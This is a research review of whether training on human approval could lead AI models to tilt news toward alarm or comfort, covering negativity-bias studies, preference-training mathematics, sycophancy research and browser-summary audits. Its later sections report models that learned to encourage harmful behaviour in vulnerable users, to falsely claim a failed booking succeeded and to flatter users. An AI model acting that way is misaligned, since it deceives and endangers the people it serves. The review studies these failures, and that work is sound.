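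There are signs that people don't always choose the news that satisfies them. In a laboratory experiment that Soroka describes in *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames*, participants interested in politics were more likely to select negative stories, but participants' selections did not match the preferences they gave in a survey. In PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests*, Claire Robertson, the lead author of the Upworthy study, recalls reading one bad story after another during the Covid pandemic: "I knew it made me feel bad, but I kept going back".

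*The Paradox of Negative News* suggests that timing is part of the explanation. The study tracked people's behaviour in a realistic social media feed of real news. Participants were at first more likely to engage with negative stories, but that advantage faded after a few seconds, while interest in positive stories held up better. Users usually judge an assistant's answer after reading some of it, so their approval may favour calmer news than their clicks would.

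An average also can't show how much readers differ. Suppose each added negative word made half of Upworthy's visitors 10% more likely to click and the other half 5.4% less likely. The average would still be a rise of 2.3%, the same as if every visitor had that mild preference. With visitors split this way, an assistant that served each person's taste would make the news gloomier for half of them and less gloomy for the rest. If they all had the same mild preference, it would make the news slightly gloomier for everyone.

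### Audiences that don't respond to gloom

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* combined over 150,000 headline tests from 398 news platforms around the world and found that negative wording had no effect on average, though the platforms differed sharply. Upworthy may have had one of the audiences that respond to negative words, which would make its result compatible with this one, but the larger set of tests is the better guide to readers in general.

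The same researchers ran five experiments with 8,369 participants to find out why platforms differ. The important difference was whether readers wanted credible information or enjoyment. The content of the stories and readers' expectations of a particular site did not explain the results. Readers who wanted credible information took negative wording as an attempt to manipulate them and engaged less, even when the topic was important to society. The same wording could make a story more appealing to readers who wanted enjoyment. The researchers concluded that platforms attract audiences with different goals.

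These experiments support the idea that people differ, but also suggest that the differences may not be fixed. Someone may want credible information about a vaccine in the morning and an entertaining scandal in the evening. A person who asks an assistant whether to worry about the job market probably wants a credible answer, so alarmist wording might make them approve less of the assistant, even if they enjoy alarming headlines elsewhere.

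Some of the demand for bad news is specifically for bad news about out-groups, the groups a reader doesn't belong to. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, language about group identity alone raised it by 5.9%, and the two together raised it by 9.9%. Negativity about out-groups raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about in-groups. The archive doesn't record who read each headline, so the comparison can't account for each reader's own group.

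People's sharing habits follow a similar pattern. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that users were more inclined to share negative political articles about the opposing side, and that the effect of negativity varied by news site and social media platform. A person who shares every grim story about the other party but skips those about their own prefers political slant. An assistant that assumed this person likes bad news in general would misjudge what they want to hear about the economy when their own party is in power.

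### How much people differ

In 2019, Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir published a study of how people's bodies react to the news. According to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*, about 1,100 people in 17 countries watched seven BBC World News stories in random order while finger sensors recorded their pulse and their skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. On average, participants had higher skin conductance and more variable heart rates during the negative stories. But the difference was not statistically significant in every country, and it varied a great deal from person to person. PsyPost's *Negative news evokes stronger psychophysiological reactions than positive news* reports that a person's country explained little of this variation.

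Some of the variation must be noise. With only seven stories, a single story that touched on a viewer's own life could change their result, and one session can't separate such chance effects from lasting differences. Arousal also doesn't show what people prefer, since their hearts race at things they want to avoid too. Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, suggests comparing the recordings with surveys or interviews about what people want from the news. He also quotes the researchers' view that many people may have "rather different or perhaps more mutable preferences". An assistant would have trouble learning and serving preferences that change.

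Long-term records are more useful here. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed the choices of roughly 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months. They found stable differences between people in how strongly they favoured negative news. They also considered a serious complication, which is how far the app's personalised feed sustains these differences. If an app shows more crime stories to somebody who opened several last month, that person will probably open more this month, even if their taste hasn't changed.

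Surveys avoid this problem, though they rely on self-reports. *Individual-level differences in negativity biases in news selection* introduced a survey measure of the bias and applied it in the United States, Canada and Sweden. Some respondents were more prone to choose negative news than others, and repeat interviews with the same people showed that some of these differences persisted. The researchers think the bias reflects both long-term personality and short-term circumstances. It also correlated with people's economic and political attitudes, so what looks like a taste for negative news may partly be an opinion about how things are going.

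Christopher Kelly and Tali Sharot, two psychologists at University College London, have measured related tendencies in the same people more than once. In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (2024), 287 people browsed the web for 20 minutes a day over five days and handed over their browsing histories. Software scored the text of each page for negative and positive words. In *Individual differences in information-seeking* (2021), Kelly and Sharot asked people whether they wanted to know each of 40 facts, how useful each fact would be, and how they would feel if they learned it or never learned it. They used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to feelings when deciding what to find out.

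The table gives the consistency of these tendencies as an intraclass correlation. It is 1 when each person scores the same every time, and close to 0 when a person's two scores are no more alike than scores from two different people.

| Tendency | People | Period | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity of the pages a person browsed | 287 | 5 days | 0.55 |
| Positivity of the pages a person browsed | 287 | 5 days | 0.63 |
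| Weight on feelings, for facts about oneself | 124 | About 3 weeks | 0.54 |
| Weight on feelings, for financial facts | 82 | About 3 weeks | 0.33 |

The financial facts are the closest to news, since one of them was the unemployment rate in Europe, but their consistency is the lowest, at 0.33. If that figure is treated as an ordinary correlation, someone in the top half for this weight would have about a 61% chance of being there again three weeks later, compared with 50% by luck. The browsing scores are more consistent, but five days is a short time, and the pages could be about anything. A person who spent the week reading about a parent's illness would have a consistently negative score without any taste for bad news.

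### Whether pessimists want gloom

People call someone a "pessimist" for being in a low mood, for believing that things are going badly, or for liking gloomy news. Researchers have studied how mood and belief affect what people choose, but they have hardly studied the liking for gloomy news.

Psychologists have two opposing ideas about how mood affects what people choose to read. One is mood-congruent choice, in which people pick material that matches how they already feel. The other is mood management, in which they pick material that will make them feel better. An assistant that catered to a sad user would make the news sound worse if the first idea is right, and better if the second is.

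Kelly and Sharot's browsing research mostly supports the idea that people choose material that matches their mood. People who reported a worse mood before browsing visited more negative pages, and those who visited more negative pages reported a worse mood afterwards. To test whether one caused the other, the researchers had 55 people read two very negative pages and 47 read two neutral ones. The first group ended up in a worse mood. When everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, that group visited pages with an average negativity score of 0.034, compared with 0.026 for the second group.

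The difference is moderate. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the negative pages would have made the more negative choices about 62% of the time. Mood may not fully explain the difference, because someone who has just read about a disaster may look up more about it out of curiosity. The link between browsing and mental health is weaker. People with more symptoms of anxiety, depression and related problems visited slightly more negative pages, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14 in two samples.

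Beliefs seem to guide people's choice of news more strongly than emotions do. Spreen and Jost (2026), in *Attitudes or Emotions as News Compasses*, offered 1,002 people in Germany a choice of news stories about migration that varied in stance and emotional tone. Participants chose negative news and news opposed to migration most often. Those who felt negative emotions about migration were more likely to select negative stories, while positive emotions had no effect. But existing attitudes had a stronger and more consistent influence, and most people picked stories that agreed with their views.

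The economic models leave open whether a reader who expects bad news will choose confirmation or comfort. An experiment in Sweden comes closest to testing this. Andersen and Shehata (2025), in *Challenging the Spiral of Negativity*, repeatedly offered people news stories about Swedish schools that emphasised either positive or negative points. They had predicted a general preference for negative news, but participants preferred positive news. People with more negative beliefs about schools were nevertheless more likely to choose the negative stories.

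The pessimists may still have picked good news more often than bad. Both findings would hold if, for example, 30% of the optimists' choices and 45% of the pessimists' choices had been negative stories. The pessimists also may not have been seeking confirmation, since Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts that even readers who want only accuracy trust reports that match what they expect. Reading either kind of story left people with more positive beliefs about schools over time.

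Some evidence also supports mood management. In another of their experiments, Kelly and Sharot showed people three Google results for the same query, which led to a positive, a neutral and a negative page. Some participants also saw a label beside each result, ranging from "feel better" to "feel worse". Participants who saw the labels chose fewer negative pages than those who didn't, although the difference was barely statistically significant. In a follow-up, 200 new participants all saw the labels, and they chose positive pages 48% of the time and negative ones 24% of the time.

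It seems that people don't always foresee how a page will make them feel, and that many avoid an unpleasant one when warned. But participants may also have taken the "feel worse" label as a hint about what the experimenters wanted them to do. The researchers didn't select participants for low mood, so the result doesn't show that sad people in particular look for relief.

People with depression or anxiety describe some online content as a burden. *Difficulties Encountered by People With Depression and Anxiety on the Web* reports interviews with 21 people with these conditions and a comparison group of seven. Nearly everyone in both groups complained of upsetting or inappropriate content, but only those with depression or anxiety reported difficulties with sensitive and abusive material. One man said a single photo could affect his mood for the rest of the day. Some people limited their web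 use to avoid abuse.

These findings can be consistent if low mood leads people to negative pages they would rather have missed. Kelly and Sharot compare the pattern to rumination, in which a person goes over the same unhappy thoughts and feels worse. Judging by their reading history, these readers would seem to want alarming news, but they might say they want the opposite.

### Turning away from bad news

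Many people deal with unpleasant news by not reading it. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 42% of people across 48 countries and regions sometimes or often try to avoid the news. That is about the same as in 2025 but well above the 29% in 2017. The share is 60% or more in Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Turkey.

News avoidance can also change quickly within a country. In a single year, it rose by seven percentage points in Denmark and nine in Norway. The Reuters Institute thinks the crisis over Greenland probably contributed, along with very heavy coverage of two royal scandals in Norway. People's personalities can't change that much in a year, so the survey measures reactions to events as well as lasting preferences.

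Not all news avoiders want comfort. Singh (2026), in *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide*, lists the reasons avoiders gave in the institute's 2025 survey, when they made up 40% of respondents. Of these avoiders, 39% said the news had a bad effect on their mood, 31% felt worn out by the amount of it, 30% thought it covered war and conflict too much, and 29% thought it covered politics too much. Those who named their mood were therefore about 16% of everyone surveyed. The other avoiders might be satisfied with shorter or more varied news that was just as alarming.

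People who get news from chatbots also differ from people who avoid news. The Reuters Institute classes 38% of chatbot news users as "news lovers", compared with 22% of all respondents. Demand for comforting news may therefore be lower among assistants' current users than the figures for the whole population suggest. It could grow if people who have given up on newspapers start asking assistants for gentler summaries.

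People avoid bad financial news for a similar reason. Finance researchers use the term "ostrich effect" for investors' tendency to check their accounts less often after markets fall. An investor who doesn't plan to trade loses little by waiting, so the habit may be a harmless way to avoid distress. It becomes harmful when the account shows something the investor needs to act on.

In Kelly and Sharot's 2021 experiments, participants were keener to learn a fact when they expected that knowing it would make them feel better than not knowing. But when the facts were financial, feelings were the main motive for only 18% of people, while usefulness was the main motive for 43%. For facts about health, the figures were 20% and 58%. Most people's wish for comfort therefore seems to give way when they can use the information, which limits how far an assistant could please them with soothing answers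 to practical questions.

People can also avoid an unwelcome story without giving up the news. PsyPost's *How partisans change their news habits when the headlines look bad* reports on a study of people's browsing records. After reading a negative article about their own party, people spent less time on news for the rest of that session. Yet Republicans read slightly more news overall on days when the news was bad for their party, mainly because they turned to conservative outlets. They may have wanted reassurance, a reply to the criticism or coverage they trusted more, but browsing records don't show which.

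### Reassurance that doesn't last

Anxious people can come to need reassurance again and again. Someone who worries that a headache is a tumour asks about it and hears that it almost certainly isn't. The person feels relieved and learns to deal with the worry by asking. The doubt soon returns, often over a detail that the last answer didn't cover, and the person asks again.

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*, argue that when people ask chatbots about their health, direct reassurance may bring temporary relief but hinder long-term recovery, while overly cautious answers can also feed anxiety. One of their test questions describes a user with chest pain that doctors had already judged harmless more than 20 times, so another comforting answer is unlikely to settle the worry.

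Guo and colleagues also cite research from 2016 in which people with little health anxiety felt relieved after checking their symptoms online, while people with a lot of it, who most wanted comfort, felt more anxious. Online symptom checkers often list frightening diseases, so this research tests how anxious people respond to a mix of reassuring and alarming information, not to a purely comforting answer. Guo and colleagues' own paper argues a position, and its warning about reassurance and recovery is based on clinical experience with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, not on a measured effect.

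The same loop could develop around the news. Someone might ask every evening whether a war is about to spread, wanting to hear "no". An assistant would have to notice how this person responds to its answers to tell them from someone who likes alarming news. For example, they might stop asking after a calm answer, or push for more detail after a grim one.

### What an assistant could learn about one person

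A site can learn very little about one reader's taste from clicks. At Upworthy's average click rate, it would have to show that reader about two million headlines of each kind to detect a preference as small as the 2.3% average, at the usual 5% significance level and with a one-in-five chance of missing it. If the reader were 50% more likely to click on negative headlines, about 5,500 of each kind would be enough, but showing them at 30 headlines a day would still take about a year. An app can shorten the wait by using data on similar readers, but its estimate for any one person will still be rough.

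What people read is also a weak guide to how they are doing. With a correlation of 0.13, someone who guessed that people with above-average negativity in their browsing also had above-average symptoms would be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Conversation gives an assistant better information about users, because they say outright what they expect, what they fear and sometimes what they hope to hear. Their expectations are the easiest of these to learn, and the German and Swedish experiments both found that people's existing views affect which stories they choose. An assistant could therefore offer news that confirms a user's beliefs while knowing fairly little about the user. Matching a taste for alarming or comforting news would be harder, because the user's questions may suggest the wrong preference.

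The evidence that some people have a lasting appetite for alarming news is moderate at best. Six months of SmartNews records and the repeated surveys make it likely that people differ, over months and perhaps longer, in how much negative news they choose. But politics, beliefs, personalised feeds and events in people's lives could produce much of that difference. A stricter test would offer the same people darker and lighter accounts of the same evidence on schools, jobs, crime and war, and check whether some people chose the same kind on every subject, after accounting for their beliefs about each. Andersen and Shehata did part of this for schools. Until the rest is done, a general appetite for alarm remains plausible but unproven. The evidence for a wish for comfort is stronger, since millions of people avoid news that upsets them. For many of them, though, this wish rises and falls with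 events, and they usually stop avoiding the news when they need the information.

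## How training on approval could teach a model to tilt

In the economic models, newspaper owners choose a slant because it is profitable. An assistant could tilt the news without anyone at the company choosing that, because developers train assistants partly on what people approve of. Whether this happens depends on whether the training process has any information about the user when people give their approval, and on what else the training rewards.

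### From people's choices to a trained model

Preference training starts with a model that has already learned from examples of good answers. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person, called a rater, picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score *R*. The scores should predict the raters' choices by this rule, which comes from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons:

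P(rater picks A over B) = σ(*R*(A) − *R*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

If A and B have equal scores, raters are equally likely to pick either. If A scores 1 point higher, raters pick A about 73% of the time, and if A scores 2 points higher, about 88%.

The first model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Training on the score alone can produce strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The algorithm tries to maximise

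average reward − *β* × distance from the starting model

Here *β* (beta) is the strength of the penalty, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the ideal solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times *e* to the power *R*/*β*. If answers A and B start out equally likely, the odds of A over B after training are therefore *e* to the power (*R*(A) − *R*(B))/*β*.

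### The same raters, with and without a cue

Suppose raters compare the gloomy and bright versions of the November jobs report. To use invented numbers, half of them pick the gloomy version 70% of the time, and the other half pick the bright one 70% of the time.

If the reward model receives only the question and the answer, the two groups' preferences cancel out. The gloomy version wins 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50% of the choices, so both versions get the same score and training doesn't favour either. If 60% of the raters had liked gloom, the gloomy version would have won 54% of the time, and training would have made the news gloomier for everybody, which is a bias but not a tilt.

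Now suppose the context includes a cue about the user, such as a note that they often ask about layoffs and crashes, and that such cues identify a user's taste correctly 90% of the time. The version that matches the cue then wins

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

of the choices. The gap in reward is ln(0.66/0.34) ≈ 0.66, which matches the percentage only by coincidence. With *β* = 0.2, the odds after training are *e* to the power 0.66/0.2, or about 28 to 1, so the model gives the matching version about 96% of the time.

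Training has turned the raters' mild preference into a nearly fixed rule. A penalty strength of 1 would have matched the raters' 66%, but a strength of 0.2 raises their odds to the fifth power, which works out to about 96%. The cue is wrong about one user in ten, and those users now nearly always get the version they like less.

The result is sensitive to both the taste and the cue:

| How often users pick the version that suits their taste | How often the cue is right | Choices won by the matching version | Matching version after training |
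|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 66% | 96% |
| 70% | 60% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 90% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 60% | 51% | 55% |

The evidence on readers' tastes doesn't show which row is most realistic. Starting with a calm model wouldn't prevent the effect. If the model at first wrote the gloomy version 10% of the time, the training in the top row would raise that to 75% for users with a gloomy cue and cut it to under 1% for those with a hopeful one. Real training is messier, because answers differ in many ways at once and developers usually stop before reaching the optimum.

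### Whose approval, and what the model knows about them

A model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that it can therefore learn only what works on average across raters, not how to exploit one rater's quirks. That would lead it to soften the news for everyone or make it gloomier for everyone.

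The wording of a question can still act as a cue. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of ratings from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. A rater who reads "I'm sure a recession is coming, so how bad will it be?" might pick the gloomier answer because they imagine the person asking would prefer it. Training could then link gloomy questions to gloomy answers, even if the raters don't prefer gloomy answers themselves.

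When ratings come from users, the person rating a response is also the person whose messages and stored memories are in the context. The model can therefore learn to use those messages and memories as cues to whether that person will approve of alarming or comforting news.

### What ratings have rewarded so far

Researchers have studied approval mostly through sycophancy. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from users who introduced themselves as holding a certain view, for example in politics or philosophy, and the models' answers tended to match it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues then looked for the cause in human ratings in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. Agreement with the user's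 views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But truthfulness also improved an answer's chances, and no single feature changed them by more than about 6%.

They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant released in 2023, on 266 common misconceptions. A persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually beat the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it lost 45% of the time. Optimising answers against this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. The assistant was sycophantic before this optimisation began, so ratings can't be the only cause.

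Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker preference for agreement in three collections of ratings. They took the share of comparisons where the chosen answer was more agreeable than its rival and subtracted the share where it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote between two models' answers) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (whose raters came from five countries). Ties were the most common result, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. When users made invalid moral claims, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, but Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

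A weak preference can have a large effect after optimisation. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF. With the penalty strength from the worked example, training would raise that to about 85% if the answers didn't differ in any other way that mattered to raters.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give a more general condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. To a first approximation, training increases agreement if the starting model's answers that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than its other answers. Such gaps were common in their computational experiments and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration. The same mathematics should apply to gloomy answers when the user gives a gloomy cue, but the studies of ratings measured agreement, not how alarming the answers were.

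### When users' approval becomes the reward

Companies also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free to collect. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering people, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. Flattery would push people toward comfort, but these other responses could have made things look worse to someone who was already upset.

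OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also reported that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Because the update combined several changes, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

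Williams and colleagues studied user feedback under more controlled conditions. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small safety-trained model from Meta, and had another language model play users who gave Llama's answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They repeatedly trained Llama on this feedback and collected more. In one setting, the simulated users discussed personal problems as if with a therapist. Most rewarded sound advice, but some, whom the researchers call "gameable", rewarded encouragement to do harmful things such as taking drugs.

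When only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by background details in the context, such as signs that a user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the details didn't indicate gullibility. In a setting about politics, the assistant inferred users' opinions from their questions and learned to agree strongly with them.

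Checks for false statements may not prevent a tilt. In another setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, the booking tool failed, and users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the assistant started talking users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Training that rewards approval and filters out only falsehoods could similarly lead an assistant to please news readers by choosing what to include and emphasize.

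These experiments used simulated users and small models from 2024, in settings where the researchers expected trouble. The simulated users also gave a much clearer signal than most readers of a jobs report would. The results show that training on approval can teach a model to treat different users differently, but not how often this happens with real users.

### Warmth that changes the facts

Developers may also change the substance of answers when they mean to change only the tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took about 3,700 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers. This isn't preference training, because it uses no ratings, but it tests whether a model can learn a warmer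 tone without becoming less accurate.

The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Three models trained on cold rewrites of the same answers performed about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone didn't cause the errors. The warm models kept most of their general knowledge and mathematical ability, although the smallest scored somewhat lower on a knowledge test.

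If a sad user and a cheerful one ask a warm model the same question, the sad one is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer. The user's mood can change the substance of the answer, but this isn't necessarily a tilt, because the error rates don't show whether the wrong answers were more comforting or more alarming than the right ones.

### Routes that need no human ratings

Developers can use a language model as the rater and give it a rubric, a written list of what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write rubrics for 20 values they chose as likely to encourage sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views. After 1,000 steps of training on such rubrics, a small Llama model wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training on rubrics that favoured the opposite values. The effect was modest, and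 rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

Automated raters can also overvalue personalisation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one that drew on their stored memories and one that didn't. When the assistant had instructions to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9% of the time. When it had instructions to use memories wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

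When people clearly preferred one answer in a pair, they chose the one with memories 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, chose it 67% of the time, and an existing reward model chose it 81% of the time. Training an assistant against either scorer could therefore teach it to personalise more than its users want.

The researchers then built a reward model that scores how well an answer uses a person's memories, with weights learned from the participants' choices. It correctly predicted 73% of clear preferences and gave lower scores to answers based on unwarranted assumptions about the user. They haven't yet used it to train an assistant. Such a model could discourage tilt by penalising answers based on the assumption that a user wants gloom, or encourage it by learning that certain users like gloomy answers. But people can reject only the personalisation they notice, and they are unlikely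 to recognise a missing fact about the labour market as personalisation.

Companies can also select a tilted model when they decide what to release. OpenAI tests new models on a small number of users and compares ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. It released the April 2025 update because these users seemed to like it, even though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. Tests that average over all users would favour a tilted model. In the worked example, a model that gives everyone the same version has a 50% chance of giving a user the one they would have picked. The model that responds to the cue has about a 65% chance, so it would win the comparison.

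Usage can mislead a company even more than ratings do, because people keep using products they have doubts about. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. Some continued despite worries about dependence and one-sided validation, often because other help was unavailable or too expensive. An anxious person who asks every evening whether a war will spread would also look like a satisfied user in a count of return visits.

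An assistant could also tilt the news by applying a stored preference too broadly, such as the user's request for only good news in the morning briefing. For this to happen, developers need only train the assistant to use what it remembers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short user profile just before the question made all 14 models they tested somewhat more likely to agree when they shouldn't.

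### Why training might not produce a tilt

Raters often prefer honest answers. In Sharma and colleagues' data, truthfulness made an answer more likely to win, and corrections usually won when they came with an explanation. Voters in Chopra and colleagues' experiments avoided newsletters slanted against their own side. Some readers might therefore prefer a balanced account of the jobs report to either one-sided version.

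A moderate reward for candour can outweigh a mild preference for gloomy or comforting answers. Suppose the worked example also includes a balanced version, scored halfway between the other two. If all three versions start out equally likely, the trained model gives users the version that matches their cue about 82% of the time. If developers add 1 point for including all the important facts, which only the balanced version does, the balanced version appears about 96% of the time and the matching one about 3%.

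However, the scorer has to recognise what is missing. A fact-checker would give both one-sided versions of the jobs report equal marks. To reward the balanced version, the scorer would have to know which facts each one-sided version omits and judge that readers need them.

Developers do try to train models to be candid. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, OpenAI promised to train against sycophancy and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised more personalisation, which could give models more cues about each user. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty on agreeable answers that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. A similar penalty might work for tilt, but developers would first need a way to score how alarming an answer is.

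The signal in the ratings may also be too weak for a model to learn. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and chose the same side 68% of the time, or 59% for preferences they had first called slight. Someone with the 70% taste in the worked example would repeat their earlier choice 58% of the time, about as often as participants did for slight preferences. Length and layout may also obscure the effect of tone. The number of headings and the relative length of the answers were the two factors that best predicted participants' preferences.

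But training can combine ratings from everyone who shares a cue, so it doesn't need a year of clicks from each reader. By the statistical standard used earlier for clicks, about 75 ratings would distinguish a 66% preference from an even split. A 51% preference, as in the last row of the table, would take nearly 20,000. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, so a company could collect that many, even though only some users rate answers and many ratings concern other subjects.

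A model might also learn to match its users in conversations about other subjects and then do the same with news. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that even when raters have good reasons to reward agreement, their ratings could teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, harmful behaviour learned in one setting often carried over to others. If this happened with news, the model would probably match the beliefs and feelings that users express, as it had learned to do elsewhere. It would then tilt more towards what people expect than towards what they would like to hear.

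## How assistants change the tone of news by default

An assistant that knows nothing about its user still has to choose which facts to report and how to word them. Researchers have compared news articles with the summaries that assistants write without information about the reader. In the most detailed of these audits, from July 2026, the summaries were usually calmer than the articles.

### Three browsers and 13,777 articles

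Some web browsers now include an assistant that summarises the open page. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. They sampled political articles published between January 2024 and June 2025 by 15 US outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In early 2026, a script opened each article in each browser and asked for a summary in the default way. All three browsers gave usable summaries of 13,777 articles, 41,331 summaries in total.

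The researchers scored articles and summaries with the same tools. A classifier trained on news outlets' Facebook posts labelled texts as negative or not, and the language model GPT-5.2 rated the anger and fear in each text as absent, moderate or strong. On a sample of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, these labels matched a human annotator's 85% of the time for negativity, 80% for anger and 74% for fear.

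On average, the browsers gave neutral summaries of 34.8% of negative articles and negative summaries of 8.8% of neutral ones. They reduced anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and added anger to 2.3% of the rest. They reduced fear in 21.2% of the articles that expressed it and added fear to 11.7% of the rest. The table shows the overall result, calculated from the researchers' label counts.

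| Share of texts with | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative language | 49% | 35% | 35% | 38% |
| Any anger | 60% | 20% | 33% | 41% |
| Any fear | 78% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Strong fear | 14% | 7% | 9% | 11% |

Edge removed far more anger than the other browsers. It also added fear to only 6% of the articles that had none, versus 15% for Chrome and 14% for Comet. The percentages for fear make additions look more common than they were, because articles with fear outnumbered those without it by more than three to one. The average browser reduced fear in about 2,270 articles and added it to about 360.

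The fear scores are the least reliable, because GPT-5.2 labeled 78% of political articles as containing fear, which suggests that its threshold was low. Some of the softening may also come from shortening a text, whether a person or an assistant does it. Longer articles were more likely to lose anger and fear, and the study had no human-written summaries for comparison.

To measure accuracy, another model, GPT-5.5, checked each sentence of a summary against the article. On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor contradicted 14.7%. Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, followed by Comet with 83.4% and Chrome with 76.6%. Most of the errors were loose wording, misattributed statements or added background. In a hand-checked sample of 880 sentences, only nine contained an invented claim, but these were in nine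 different summaries out of 90.

This accuracy score covers only what a summary includes, so a summary could omit the most worrying fact in an article and still score 100%. Omission is a problem in medical summaries. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only five invented facts.

### Why fear outlasts anger

Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that contained no fear but that all three browsers had turned into fearful summaries. Fear usually increased because the summary stated a threat or criticism more directly and dropped the hedging. One MSNBC article spent 20 paragraphs on the "DOGE dividend checks" that some Americans had hoped to receive, with quotes from both sides and detailed arithmetic. The summaries opened with the news that the payments were almost certainly not coming. Another article began by reporting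 that a fire was under control and then described how it started, while the summaries began with the outbreak.

These changes rarely involved invented facts. They are evidence for part of the fourth premise, that an assistant can serve a taste for alarm or comfort without saying anything detectably false. Commercial assistants make news more or less alarming through order, emphasis and omission, three of the channels used in the two versions of the jobs report, but the audit doesn't show that they do so to suit anyone's taste.

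Fear and anger probably differ because anger often comes from a writer's wording, which a summary can replace, while fear often comes from the event itself. A summary of a story about a missile strike, for example, still has to mention the strike. Xia and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their results by topic fit it. The browsers reduced fear in 36% of fearful articles about religion and 30% of those about elections, but in only 17% of those about crime or immigration.

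Their political results are similar. Articles favourable to Republicans got more neutral summaries 41.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% for articles critical of Republicans. Part of this gap may be bias against Republicans, since Edge softened pro-Republican articles much more than the other browsers did. But when the researchers read a sample, they found that praise often consisted of positive framing, which is easily lost in a summary, while criticism was often the substance of the article.

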